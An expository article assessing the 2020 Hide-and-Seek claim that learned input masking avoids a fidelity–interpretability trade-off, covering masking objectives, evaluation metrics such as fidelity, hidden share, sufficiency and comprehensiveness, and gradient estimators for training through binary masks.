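# Fidelity and interpretability in learned input masking: is the trade-off real?

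## Learned input masking and the claim that the trade-off is misleading

Learned input masking is a way of building a classifier that also shows which part of its input it relied on. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current image classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's many numerical settings until its outputs match the correct answers, called labels, on a large set of examples. The input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review, or a patient's age in a medical record. An input mask assigns each feature either a one, which leaves it visible, or a zero, which hides it.

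In learned masking, a network called the selector produces a new mask for each input. A second network, the predictor, then classifies what the mask leaves visible. If the predictor still gets the answer right, the visible part is offered as the explanation.

Researchers have long suspected that making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. In the preprint *Hide-and-Seek*, Tagaris and Stafylopatis (2020) trained pairs of networks that hid more than 95% of the pixels in small images and kept nearly all of their accuracy. They concluded that the supposed trade-off is misleading.

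### Why anyone would hide the input

High accuracy alone shows little about what a classifier has learned. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow. A classifier could identify every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. To find out whether it does, one can cover the bear and check whether the answer stays the same.

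Removing features and measuring the effect on the model is ordinary causal reasoning. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing explanation methods that work this way. It traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance.

Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest destroying region as the smallest part of an image whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part that allows a confident classification by itself. In their example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region is a scrap containing part of one whiskered face. The classifier is over 90% confident in "seal" on that scrap alone, though Dabkowski and Gal think even a human would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region is much larger because it has to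 include all the evidence for seals. The systems at issue in the 2020 claim search for sufficient regions.

A separate search for such a region in each image usually takes more than a hundred rounds of adjustment. A trained selector finds the region in a single pass, which is the practical reason for using one.

### One image, step by step

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, is a greyscale grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 features.

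The selector receives all 784 pixel values, without the label, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A second step turns these numbers into ones and zeros, either by a fixed cut-off or by a weighted coin toss for each pixel (Tagaris and Stafylopatis tried both). If 39 pixels become ones, the hidden share, or fraction of features that the mask hides, is 745 out of 784, or 95%.

Something has to go where the hidden pixels were. As Covert and colleagues point out, most models need a value for every feature and cannot simply go without one. So each hidden feature gets a replacement value, which may be zero, an average or a random draw. For a pixel with value x, mask entry m and replacement value r, the predictor receives

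m × x + (1 − m) × r

which is x when m is 1 and r when m is 0.

The choice of r matters. Dabkowski and Gal note that painting a region green could add evidence for grass, and so for animals that often appear on grass. The usual choice on MNIST, zero, creates a different problem because it is also the value of the black background. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, report that only 19% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are lit. A mask that hid every unlit pixel and replaced it with zero would therefore have a hidden share of about 81% but leave the image unchanged.

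The predictor takes the resulting grid and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. If the highest is for 7, the predictor has classified the image correctly from the 39 selected pixels. But the selector saw all 784 pixels when it chose those 39, so the pattern of selected pixels can itself carry information about the label, a problem known as leakage.

### Three ways to train the pair

Selector–predictor systems differ mainly in how they train the predictor, and this determines what we can infer from a correct answer on a masked image.

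Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking network for each of three existing image classifiers, using 250,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet and leaving the classifiers unchanged. This method can therefore be applied to a classifier that already exists. But the classifiers were trained on whole images, so an image with blanked regions is unlike anything in their training (a distribution shift), and their output can depend as much on the blanks as on what remains. Dabkowski and Gal found that a suitably jagged mask, with changes almost invisible to a person, could make a classifier stop recognising a tabby cat. To make this less likely, they penalised jagged masks and randomly varied what replaced the masked regions during training. Half the time they used a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise they used a random colour with noise.

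In **joint training**, the selector and the predictor learn together from the start on one objective, so each adapts to the other. An early example, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), trained one network to pick words from beer reviews and another to predict the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. The first network was given no labels for which words to pick. For ratings of the beer's appearance, it kept about 14% of the words, and 96% of these came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. Tagaris and Stafylopatis also used joint training, calling the selector the "hider" and the predictor the "seeker". Joint training removes the distribution shift because the predictor trains on inputs masked by the same selector, but the two networks can also develop conventions that work only between them.

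Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, train the predictor on random masks that keep each feature of each training example independently with probability 1/2. The selector is trained against this predictor. Their standard procedure updates both networks in the same loop but never uses the selector's masks to update the predictor, and they report that training the predictor to completion first works about as well. The predictor learns to make predictions with any feature missing, and which features are missing during its training has nothing to do with the label. This makes its task harder, because the number of possible subsets of visible features doubles with every feature added. In a 784-pixel image, the random masks also leave about 392 pixels visible, give or take a few dozen, so the predictor will practically never have trained on a mask that leaves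 only 39.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared two selectors with the same objective. One was trained against a single fixed classifier, and the other against a pool of saved versions of a classifier that kept learning on masked images. On ImageNet photographs, using the pool reduced the error rate in locating the main object from 35.7% to 33.4%. But Phang and colleagues stress that the first selector finds what matters to one given classifier, while the second is meant to find everything that could matter to any classifier. The second may therefore be a poor guide to a specific classifier.

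Joint training calls for similar caution. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish systems trained on the true labels from systems trained to reproduce an existing classifier's outputs. A pair trained from scratch on labels, as in the 2020 experiments, is a new model with masks built in. Its masks can at most explain how that new model works, not the decisions of the unmasked classifier used for comparison.

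### The objective and its two terms

Despite these differences, most of the methods optimise roughly the same thing. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, a later method that borrows its names from the 2020 preprint, state it in a form that covers much of the family. Averaged over the training examples, the networks minimise

−log p(correct label | visible features) + λ × (number of visible features)

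The first term is the classification loss. It is 0 when the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls, to about 0.11 at 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.1 (using natural logarithms). The second term adds a penalty of λ for each visible feature.

Suppose that showing ten more pixels of the handwritten 7 would raise the probability of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.9, which lowers the classification loss by about 0.12. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for the ten pixels is 0.10, so showing them lowers the total loss. At λ = 0.02, the penalty is 0.20, so the total loss is lower if the selector hides them, even though the predictor then assigns the correct label a lower probability.

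The objective needs both terms. Without the penalty, as Senetaire and colleagues observe, the selector can show every feature, and the mask then explains nothing. Without the classification loss, the mask that minimizes the objective hides everything. Tagaris and Stafylopatis weight the classification loss by α and the count of visible pixels by 1 − α, but dividing through by α gives the form above with λ = (1 − α)/α. Other variations are also minor. Some methods fix the number of visible features in advance instead of penalizing it, and others add a penalty for scattered selections, so that the mask shows a phrase or a patch rather than isolated words or dots.

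The two terms conflict because hiding a feature can only remove information. A predictor that made the best possible use of its input would never do worse, on average, with more of it, but the penalty still favors hiding features.

How much accuracy this loses depends on the data. If the label depends on only a few features, the mask can hide the others without losing accuracy. Jethani and colleagues use artificial datasets of this kind, with eleven random numbers per example of which at most five determine the label's probability, and they say that no trade-off is necessary there. For real data, they take the usual view that a smaller selection is easier for a person to interpret but likely to reduce accuracy, and they accept masks that keep accuracy within 5% of a model that sees every feature. In general, a curve called the frontier gives the best accuracy attainable at each hidden share,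 and there is a real trade-off, in this sense, wherever the frontier slopes downward.

### The 2020 argument in four premises

The trade-off that Tagaris and Stafylopatis set out to examine was originally broader than this. They describe it as a matter of model capacity: a harder task calls for a more complex network, and a more complex network is harder to understand. Adding a hidden layer to a simple network, for example, lets it represent more complicated relationships but removes the direct line from each input to the output. They then replace both sides of this trade-off with quantities that one can compute. Their conclusion rests on an argument which they do not number, but which comes to this:

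1. Fidelity (accuracy with masking, divided by the accuracy of the same kind of classifier without masking) and hidden share measure the two goals, predictive performance and interpretability.
2. Jointly trained pairs scored high on both measures at once.
3. The accuracy of those pairs came from the pixels that the mask left visible.
4. What held on four small image datasets holds generally.

Therefore the claim that fidelity and interpretability trade off against each other is misleading.

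Premise 1 is partly a matter of definition. Tagaris and Stafylopatis acknowledge that deep networks cannot be fully transparent and adopt a more lenient standard, under which a model is interpretable if it can indicate which inputs it took into account, and more interpretable the fewer it indicates. Lei and colleagues take the same step, requiring a selection to be "short and sufficient" and openly assuming that a short selection is interpretable.

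Premise 2 comes from the experiments. In the best run on each dataset, fidelity was between 92% and 99.5% with 95% to 99% of the pixels hidden.

Premise 3 is unstated. Tagaris and Stafylopatis reason that if the visible information is enough for a correct classification, then the mask has picked out the most important part of the input. That seems to follow from the system's design, since the predictor receives only the masked image. The argument needs Premise 3 because a high score on both measures matters only if the few visible pixels made that score possible.

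Premise 4 extends the result from images of digits, clothing and two sets of tiny colour photographs to classifiers in general. Tagaris and Stafylopatis expect their framework to adapt to nearly any application, including text and tables, but they ran it only on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller.

Calling the trade-off "misleading" might mean that interpretability usually reduces accuracy less than people assume, or that any reduction is negligible. The abstract is closer to the second, stronger reading, with a high degree of interpretability "without sacrificing their predictive power". The discussion of CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset, which has a hundred classes, is closer to the first. Tagaris and Stafylopatis write there that the trade-off "seems a bit tougher to overcome".

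## How fidelity and interpretability are measured

Premise 1 needs one number that tracks how well a masked classifier predicts and another that tracks how interpretable it is. Tagaris and Stafylopatis use

F = accuracy with masking / accuracy without masking

I = number of hidden features / number of all features

where F is fidelity and I is the hidden share.

Their example for F is a model with 60% accuracy without masking and 50% with it. Its fidelity is 50/60, or 83.3%, and they describe it as having sacrificed 17% of its performance to become interpretable. How bad that is depends on the number of classes, which the example doesn't specify. With a hundred equally common classes, random guessing would be right 1% of the time, so 50% is still far above chance. With two equally common classes, the masked model does no better than guessing, but its fidelity is still 83.3%.

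For I, they take a sentence of eleven words: "Although the food wasn't bad, we didn't have a good time." Three models all classify it as negative. One shows every word with a positive or negative charge, five in all, so it hides 6 of 11 words and I is 54.5%. Another shows only the three negative words, for an I of 72.7%. The last shows just the two most important words, "didn't" and "good", and reaches 81.8%, which makes it the most interpretable of the three. (The preprint's verbal definition of interpretability is the percentage of the input that the model presents as its explanation, which would reverse this ranking. The formula and the experiments use the hidden share.)

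### Combining the two numbers

Tagaris and Stafylopatis also define two scores that combine F and I. The Fidelity-to-Interpretability Ratio is FIR = F/(F + I), and they call a balanced value of 0.5 ideal. The Fidelity-Interpretability Index is FII = F × I, which they introduce for comparing models. Some awkward cases show how the scores behave:

| Case | F | I | FIR | FII |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
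| Bad at both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Almost everything hidden, most accuracy lost | 0.43 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Almost all accuracy kept, less than half hidden | 0.998 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Only the black background of MNIST hidden | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Nothing shown, most common class always guessed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

FIR is 0.5 whenever F equals I, however low both are. Tagaris and Stafylopatis give this as their reason for having FII as well. FIR can also move away from its ideal value of 0.5 when a model improves. If F and I are both 0.90, FIR is 0.50. If F then rises to 0.99 without the model showing any more pixels, FIR rises to 0.52.

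FII has the opposite weakness. It is the product of fidelity and interpretability, so swapping their values leaves it unchanged. One of the 2020 runs had a fidelity of 0.429 and a hidden share of 0.998, for an FII of 0.43. A model that kept 99.8% of its accuracy while hiding 43% of the pixels would get the same score, though few people would want the two models for the same purpose. FIR separates them, but so do F and I, which the preprint already reports for its best models.

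When most of the input is already hidden, hiding more of it also adds little to FII. Raising the hidden share on MNIST from 95% to 99% cuts the visible pixels from 39 to 8, which is a big change for anyone looking at the mask. But I rises by only about 4%, so a 4% loss of fidelity cancels the gain.

In the MNIST row, the mask hides only unlit pixels and replaces them with zero, so it leaves the input unchanged but still has an FII of 0.81.

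In the last row, 95% of the examples belong to one class, as they might in screening for a rare disease, and the unmasked classifier is 97% accurate. A predictor that gets no input and always guesses the common class is right 95% of the time. Its fidelity is 95/97, or 0.979, and its hidden share is 1, so its FII is about 0.98, higher than the best 2020 run on three of the four datasets. This doesn't discredit the 2020 scores, because the classes in those datasets are about equally common and always guessing one class would have a fidelity of little more than 0.1. But it is a mistake to compare FII across datasets, or to use it on imbalanced ones without checking what guessing would score.

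An older combined score has similar trouble. Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, as Phang and colleagues describe it, draws a box around the selected region, enlarges its contents, and gives them to the classifier. The score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the box's share of the image and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Lower is better. A box covering 20% of the image with p = 0.8 scores −1.39 in natural logarithms, and shrinking a box below 5% earns nothing more. The metric rewards compactness, which I ignores: 39 pixels scattered over a handwritten 7 make a short selection but a large box. When Phang and colleagues tested selectors trained both to keep the evidence visible and to remove it from the rest of the image, the four versions scored between 0.07 and 0.16. Simply keeping the central half of every photograph scored −0.09. So a fixed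 crop that takes no account of the image beat all four.

### Where the phrase comes from

Tagaris and Stafylopatis did not coin the phrase "fidelity-interpretability trade-off". They cite two works for it, and those works make different claims.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use the phrase as a section heading. They introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of a classifier that already exists. To explain a prediction about a document, LIME makes many variants of the document by deleting words at random, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, for instance a weighted sum of a few words. Writing f for the classifier and g for the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

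Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variants z, and π(z) gives more weight to variants close to the original document. Ω(g) is the complexity of the explanation, such as the number of words it uses.

Here, an explanation has high fidelity when the first term is small, meaning that it gives nearly the same outputs as the classifier near this document. Allowing more words can improve the match but makes the explanation longer, which is the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. The classifier's accuracy does not affect this trade-off because f stays fixed.

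The difference shows in one of LIME's test cases, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. An explanation that lists such words can be entirely faithful to the classifier, because the classifier relies on them.

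*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper from the same year, names two trade-offs and cites a 2014 position paper by Alex Freitas for both. The first is between *flexibility* and interpretability, because people cannot fully understand a model whose behaviour is very complex. The second is between *fidelity* and interpretability, and concerns how closely an explanation should follow the model it explains. The 2020 preprint describes the first trade-off, in which greater capacity makes a network harder to understand, but calls it by the second name.

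The other work the preprint cites is *Grad-CAM* (2016), which presents a method for highlighting the image regions behind a network's prediction. *Grad-CAM* does describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is much closer to what F and I measure. It also claims to avoid that trade-off by explaining existing networks without altering them.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish *predictive accuracy*, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. F compares the predictive accuracy of two models, while fidelity in LIME's sense is a kind of descriptive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues add that explaining a finished model does not change its predictive accuracy, but building interpretability into a model can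 lower it. Jointly training a selector and predictor builds interpretability in, so it makes sense to measure the resulting loss of accuracy. But a high F is not evidence for or against the trade-off that LIME's heading refers to.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Tagaris and Stafylopatis write that fidelity shows how "faithful" the masked network is to its unmasked counterpart. This suggests a further meaning, namely that the two give the same answer on the same input. F does not measure that either. Suppose two models classify the same 100 images:

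| | Masked model right | Masked model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmasked model right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Unmasked model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both are 80% accurate, so F is 1. But they give different answers on at least 30 images, and on up to 35 if their mistakes differ on the five that both get wrong.

Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If each model is wrong on 2% of inputs, they disagree on at most 4%, and F is a reasonable proxy for agreement. If each is wrong on 40%, they could disagree on 80% of inputs and still have an F of 1. F is therefore least informative about agreement when the task is hard.

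One can measure agreement directly by comparing the answers on altered inputs with the model's answers on the full inputs, without using the true labels. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) does this for text because its goal is to explain the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Its test removes the selected words and treats a larger drop in agreement as a sign of a more faithful selection.

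Accuracy may be enough for a pair used as a classifier in its own right, but agreement matters when someone uses the masks to explain the unmasked classifier.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work on text have two more measures in common use. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, defined both. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the selected words. Then

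sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

If a classifier is 90% confident on the full text, 85% confident on the selected words alone, and 30% confident on the remaining words, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. A good selection has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. (Several later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.)

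Sufficiency measures the same property as F, but more finely. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class task, the prediction and the accuracy stay the same, but sufficiency measures a drop of 0.40. Sufficiency also uses the model's own prediction on each input, whether or not it is correct.

Comprehensiveness tests the part of the input that the mask hides, which accuracy on the visible features can't do. DeYoung and colleagues ran several explanation methods on a single classifier of film reviews and averaged the scores over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Comprehensiveness was 0.187 for the words that LIME ranked highest and 0.058 for words picked at random, while sufficiency was 0.093 for LIME and 0.330 for random words. Accuracy on the full reviews would not have separated LIME from random choice, because the classifier's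 performance was the same every time.

When evidence repeats, though, a high hidden share tends to come with low comprehensiveness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example from the task of detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia talk-page comments. One comment contained two attacks, but the annotators had marked only one. On a scale where 1 is best, that selection scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness, because removing the marked attack left the other in the classifier's input. Penalizing a selector for every visible word favors the same choice. Repeated evidence is also why Dabkowski and Gal's destroying regions are larger than their sufficient regions.

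Sufficiency also has F's problem with guessing. The classifier of Wikipedia comments had learned to answer "no attack" when given no text at all. For a harmless comment in which the annotators had marked nothing, the empty selection scored 0.971. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each selection with an empty one:

1 − (confidence lost with the selection) / (confidence lost with nothing shown)

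Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.91 on the selected words and 0.90 on no text. Uncorrected sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.91), or 0.96, which looks excellent. The corrected score is 1 − 0.04/0.05, or 0.2. After this correction, the words selected for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

F could be corrected in the same way, by subtracting the accuracy of blind guessing from both the masked and unmasked accuracy before dividing. The two-class model that fell from 60% to 50% would then score 0 instead of 83.3%. The predictor that always guesses the common class would also score 0. On the 2020 datasets, where guessing is right about 10% or 1% of the time, the correction would barely change F.

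A deeper problem is that both measures rely on how a classifier responds to fragments of text, which look unlike its normal input. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by training a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, a selection, or a text with the selection removed. Full texts still went to the original classifier. For a selection, the system reported complete confidence in the predicted class, and for the remainder it reported none. For one method on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions for full texts and the words selected from them did not change. With the detector, even randomly selected words got a better combined score than any of the real methods did without it.

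Nobody suggests that ordinary classifiers behave this way, but the result shows how much the scores depend on behaviour that is irrelevant to normal use. Jointly trained pairs have a related problem. The predictor is trained only on what its selector shows, so both the full input and the hidden remainder differ from its training data. Low confidence on the remainder might mean that the evidence is gone, or just that the predictor was never trained on such inputs.

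DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two measures to systems that pass only selected words to the predictor. They regarded these systems as "inherently faithful", because we know by construction which words the predictor used, and scored the selections only on how well they matched the human markings. A footnote adds that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. Premise 3 of the 2020 argument rests on the same reasoning, and leakage is the objection to it. None of the measures described so far can detect leakage, and researchers have built separate evaluators for it.

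### What the hidden share leaves out

The hidden share measures brevity, which is reasonable to want from an explanation and which recent work still measures in some form. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports three measures of it (complexity, effective complexity and sparseness) alongside accuracy. As training made the networks more accurate, the heat maps from Grad-CAM became more concentrated, markedly so for one older network and hardly at all for a newer one. The explanations from CRAFT, another method, stayed complex throughout. Brevity can therefore depend as much on the explanation method as on the classifier. However, these networks see the whole image, so the results do not show what is lost by hiding pixels.

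A short mask can also be wrong in a way that neither F nor I captures. In the sentence about the food, a model could show only the word "bad" and answer "negative". The answer is correct, and hiding 10 of the 11 words gives an I of 90.9%, higher than for the model that showed "didn't" and "good". But the sentence says that the food *wasn't* bad.

Real systems can also perform nearly equally well while selecting quite different words. DeYoung and colleagues trained the two-network system of Lei and colleagues to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The system scored 0.917 on the task with human markings as additional training data and 0.903 without them. The word-by-word overlap between its selections and the human markings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.692 with the additional data and 0.379 without it.

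Human markings are an imperfect standard because people may mark words that a classifier never uses. On five of six datasets, Carton and colleagues found that human selections were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model overall, than for much simpler models. Some predictions also have no correct mask. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" because of the tint of the whole picture, which no choice of visible patches can express.

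Finally, the formula for I depends only on the mask and not on the person reading the explanation, although Tagaris and Stafylopatis begin by requiring explanations "that are understandable by humans". Murdoch and colleagues make this a separate requirement called *relevancy*, meaning that an explanation has to give a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different explanation of the same model. Tolerance for length also varies. Ribeiro and colleagues cite two cases from Freitas, one in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and one in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. The hidden share does not measure whether 39 visible pixels help anyone understand a classification, which would have to be tested in experiments with people.

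## The 2020 Hide-and-Seek experiments

Premise 2, that jointly trained pairs scored high on fidelity and hidden share at the same time, rests on one set of experiments. Tagaris and Stafylopatis trained their pairs on four standard small-image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes of clothing in the same greyscale format as MNIST. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten and a hundred classes respectively.

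The best pairs kept most of their accuracy with nearly all of each image hidden. Many others failed on the same images, in large part because of how they were trained. What these experiments can show about a trade-off therefore depends partly on the training.

### The two networks

The selector is built like an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then expands the list back to the image's original size. A binary layer turns the selector's output into the mask, whereas an ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Hidden pixels are set to zero. The predictor is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns.

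The predictor receives the masked image but not the mask, so it cannot distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), which describes a method for choosing features one at a time, suggests also giving the predictor the mask to remove this ambiguity.

The binary layer is either deterministic, showing only pixels whose values exceed a fixed cut-off such as 0.5, or stochastic, showing each pixel with a probability equal to its value. The two versions can give very different masks. If every pixel of a digit has a value of 0.05, the deterministic layer shows nothing, while the stochastic layer shows about 39 random pixels, with a new selection each time.

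Ellinson and colleagues' 2026 method has no binary layer and lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. This avoids the training problem described below, but a feature with an entry of 0.1 still influences what the predictor receives. With a binary mask, the value of a hidden pixel never reaches the predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), a study of selectors for text, calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion".

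### Training through a hard threshold

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable setting, the training software calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the setting changed slightly. It then moves the setting in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds the gradients by working backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation and multiplying the steps' rates of change.

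A hard threshold breaks this chain. Suppose the selector outputs 0.42 for a pixel and the cut-off is 0.5, so the pixel stays hidden. At 0.43 the pixel would still be hidden and the prediction and loss would be the same, so the slope is zero. Bengio, Léonard and Courville explain in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) that the slope of such a function is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no useful gradient gets through. The predictor can still learn, but the selector gets no indication of which pixels to show.

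Tagaris and Stafylopatis used estimators, which are rules for guessing a useful gradient where the true one is zero or hard to compute. Changing each setting slightly and measuring the effect on the loss separately would be impractical, because a network has far too many settings.

The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues trace to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The threshold works normally when the network makes a prediction. When the software works backwards, it pretends that the threshold wasn't there. Write m for the mask entry, p for the selector's number between 0 and 1, and a for the raw value from which the selector computes p by means of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The estimator then has two common versions:

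gradient for a ≈ ∂L/∂m

gradient for a ≈ ∂L/∂m × p × (1 − p)

Here ∂L/∂m is the rate at which the loss L would change as the pixel faded in, and the extra factor p × (1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. Suppose ∂L/∂m is −0.3, so showing the pixel would lower the loss. Without the extra factor, the gradient is −0.3 at every p. With it, the gradient is −0.073 at p = 0.42 but only −0.006 at p = 0.02, so a hidden pixel with p near 0 is slow to reappear. Papers use "straight-through" for both versions, an ambiguity that *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

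When the replacement value is zero, ∂L/∂m for a black pixel is exactly zero, because blending black with black changes nothing. The classification loss therefore provides no gradient toward showing the pixel, while the penalty always pushes toward hiding it. A selector can thus learn to hide the black background of MNIST without increasing the classification loss.

Straight-through gradients are biased, so they are wrong on average and not just noisy. Bengio and colleagues note that they have the right sign for a single layer of thresholds, but not necessarily when they pass back through more layers. The method is still used, for example in *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026), which uses the version with the extra factor to train on/off switches inside a network. In *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, Ying (2026)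 proved that for one simple network, under certain conditions, straight-through training is the same as ordinary gradient descent on a well-behaved loss. That setting is very different from two deep networks that keep adapting to each other.

Slope annealing is a refinement meant to reduce the bias. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced it for networks that learn where segments of text or handwriting end. When working backwards, they replaced the threshold with a ramp:

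max(0, min(1, (s × x + 1)/2))

Chung and colleagues increased the slope s during training, a method called annealing, to bring the ramp closer to a step. At s = 1, the ramp rises between x = −1 and x = 1. At s = 5, it rises five times as steeply between −0.2 and 0.2 and is flat elsewhere, so only decisions close to the threshold still receive a gradient. Starting with a steep ramp can make training difficult, so they raised s slowly. In one experiment they added 0.04 per epoch (one pass through the training data), and s took 100 epochs to reach its maximum of 5. Annealing improved the result slightly, from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character on a standard text-prediction task. They did not use it on larger text collections because a good schedule was hard to find.

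Tagaris and Stafylopatis used a much steeper schedule. Their formula also places the slope outside the sigmoid, where it would multiply every gradient by the same amount instead of sharpening the step. This may be a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what they tested under this name.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, works only with the stochastic layer. It tosses the coin, looks at the resulting loss, and uses

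(m − p) × L

as the gradient for a. Bengio and colleagues prove that this is right on average. For a single pixel with p = 0.2, let the loss be 0.5 if the pixel is visible and 0.7 if it is hidden. The true gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.032. When the coin shows the pixel, REINFORCE gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and when the coin hides it, −0.2 × 0.7 = −0.14. One value in five has the wrong sign and is more than ten times too large, although the average comes out at −0.032.

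Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces this noise. In the example, subtracting 0.54 gives exactly −0.032 whichever way the coin lands. But a real mask has 784 or 1,024 coins and only one loss, so the estimate for each pixel also includes the effect of all the other coins, which no constant can remove. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information* rejects REINFORCE for this reason and uses a smoothed random choice instead.

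Bengio and colleagues compared these estimators on MNIST, in a network whose switches turned internal units on and off. The straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for their version of REINFORCE, which also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switches.

### The falling weight and the collapses

Tagaris and Stafylopatis lower α, the weight on the classification loss, during training. It starts at 1, where the penalty per visible pixel, λ = (1 − α)/α, is 0 and the loss does not reward hiding pixels. Whenever the classification loss stops improving, α falls and the penalty rises. The selector and classifier therefore train first with many pixels visible and then with fewer.

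The penalty's late start matters because an untrained predictor can't use any of the pixels. If showing pixels were penalized from the beginning, the selector would lower the penalty by hiding them all before the predictor had learned to use them.

The same thing can happen later. Suppose α has fallen to 0.9 in a ten-class task, which makes λ about 0.11. With a blank image, the predictor can only give each class a probability of 0.1, so the classification loss is 2.30 and the penalty is zero. A mask with 39 visible pixels has a penalty of 4.33, so its total loss is higher than the blank image's even if every prediction is perfect. A mask with 12 visible pixels has a penalty of 1.33, so its total loss can be lower. If α drops this far while the selector still shows 39 pixels, the selector and predictor have to find a mask with far fewer visible pixels quickly, and the easiest way to lower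 the loss is to hide everything.

This is a collapse in which the penalty dominates, the selector hides essentially the whole image, and the predictor can only guess. The selector and predictor are unlikely to recover. A predictor that has adapted to blank images gives the same answer for any input, so revealing one more pixel adds to the penalty without improving the classification.

An adaptive schedule reduces this risk but can't remove it. The classification loss may stop improving because the predictor has learned all it can from the visible pixels, or because training is stuck. The schedule increases the reward for hiding pixels in either case, which makes the problem worse if training is stuck.

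### The best runs

Tagaris and Stafylopatis report the fidelity and hidden share below for the best run on each dataset. The other two columns follow from those figures, and FII is fidelity multiplied by hidden share.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Hidden share | Visible pixels | FII |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.83% | 98.46% | about 12 of 784 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.54% | 98.67% | about 10 of 784 | 0.982 |
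| CIFAR-10 | 95.95% | 96.15% | about 39 of 1,024 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.46% | 95.51% | about 46 of 1,024 | 0.883 |

MNIST's black background explains only part of these results. If 19% of the pixels in an average image are lit, as Senetaire and colleagues found, the digit covers about 149 pixels. The best run showed at most 12 of them, so it hid more than nine-tenths of the digit itself. On CIFAR-10, the predictor had 39 pixels from which to classify each image.

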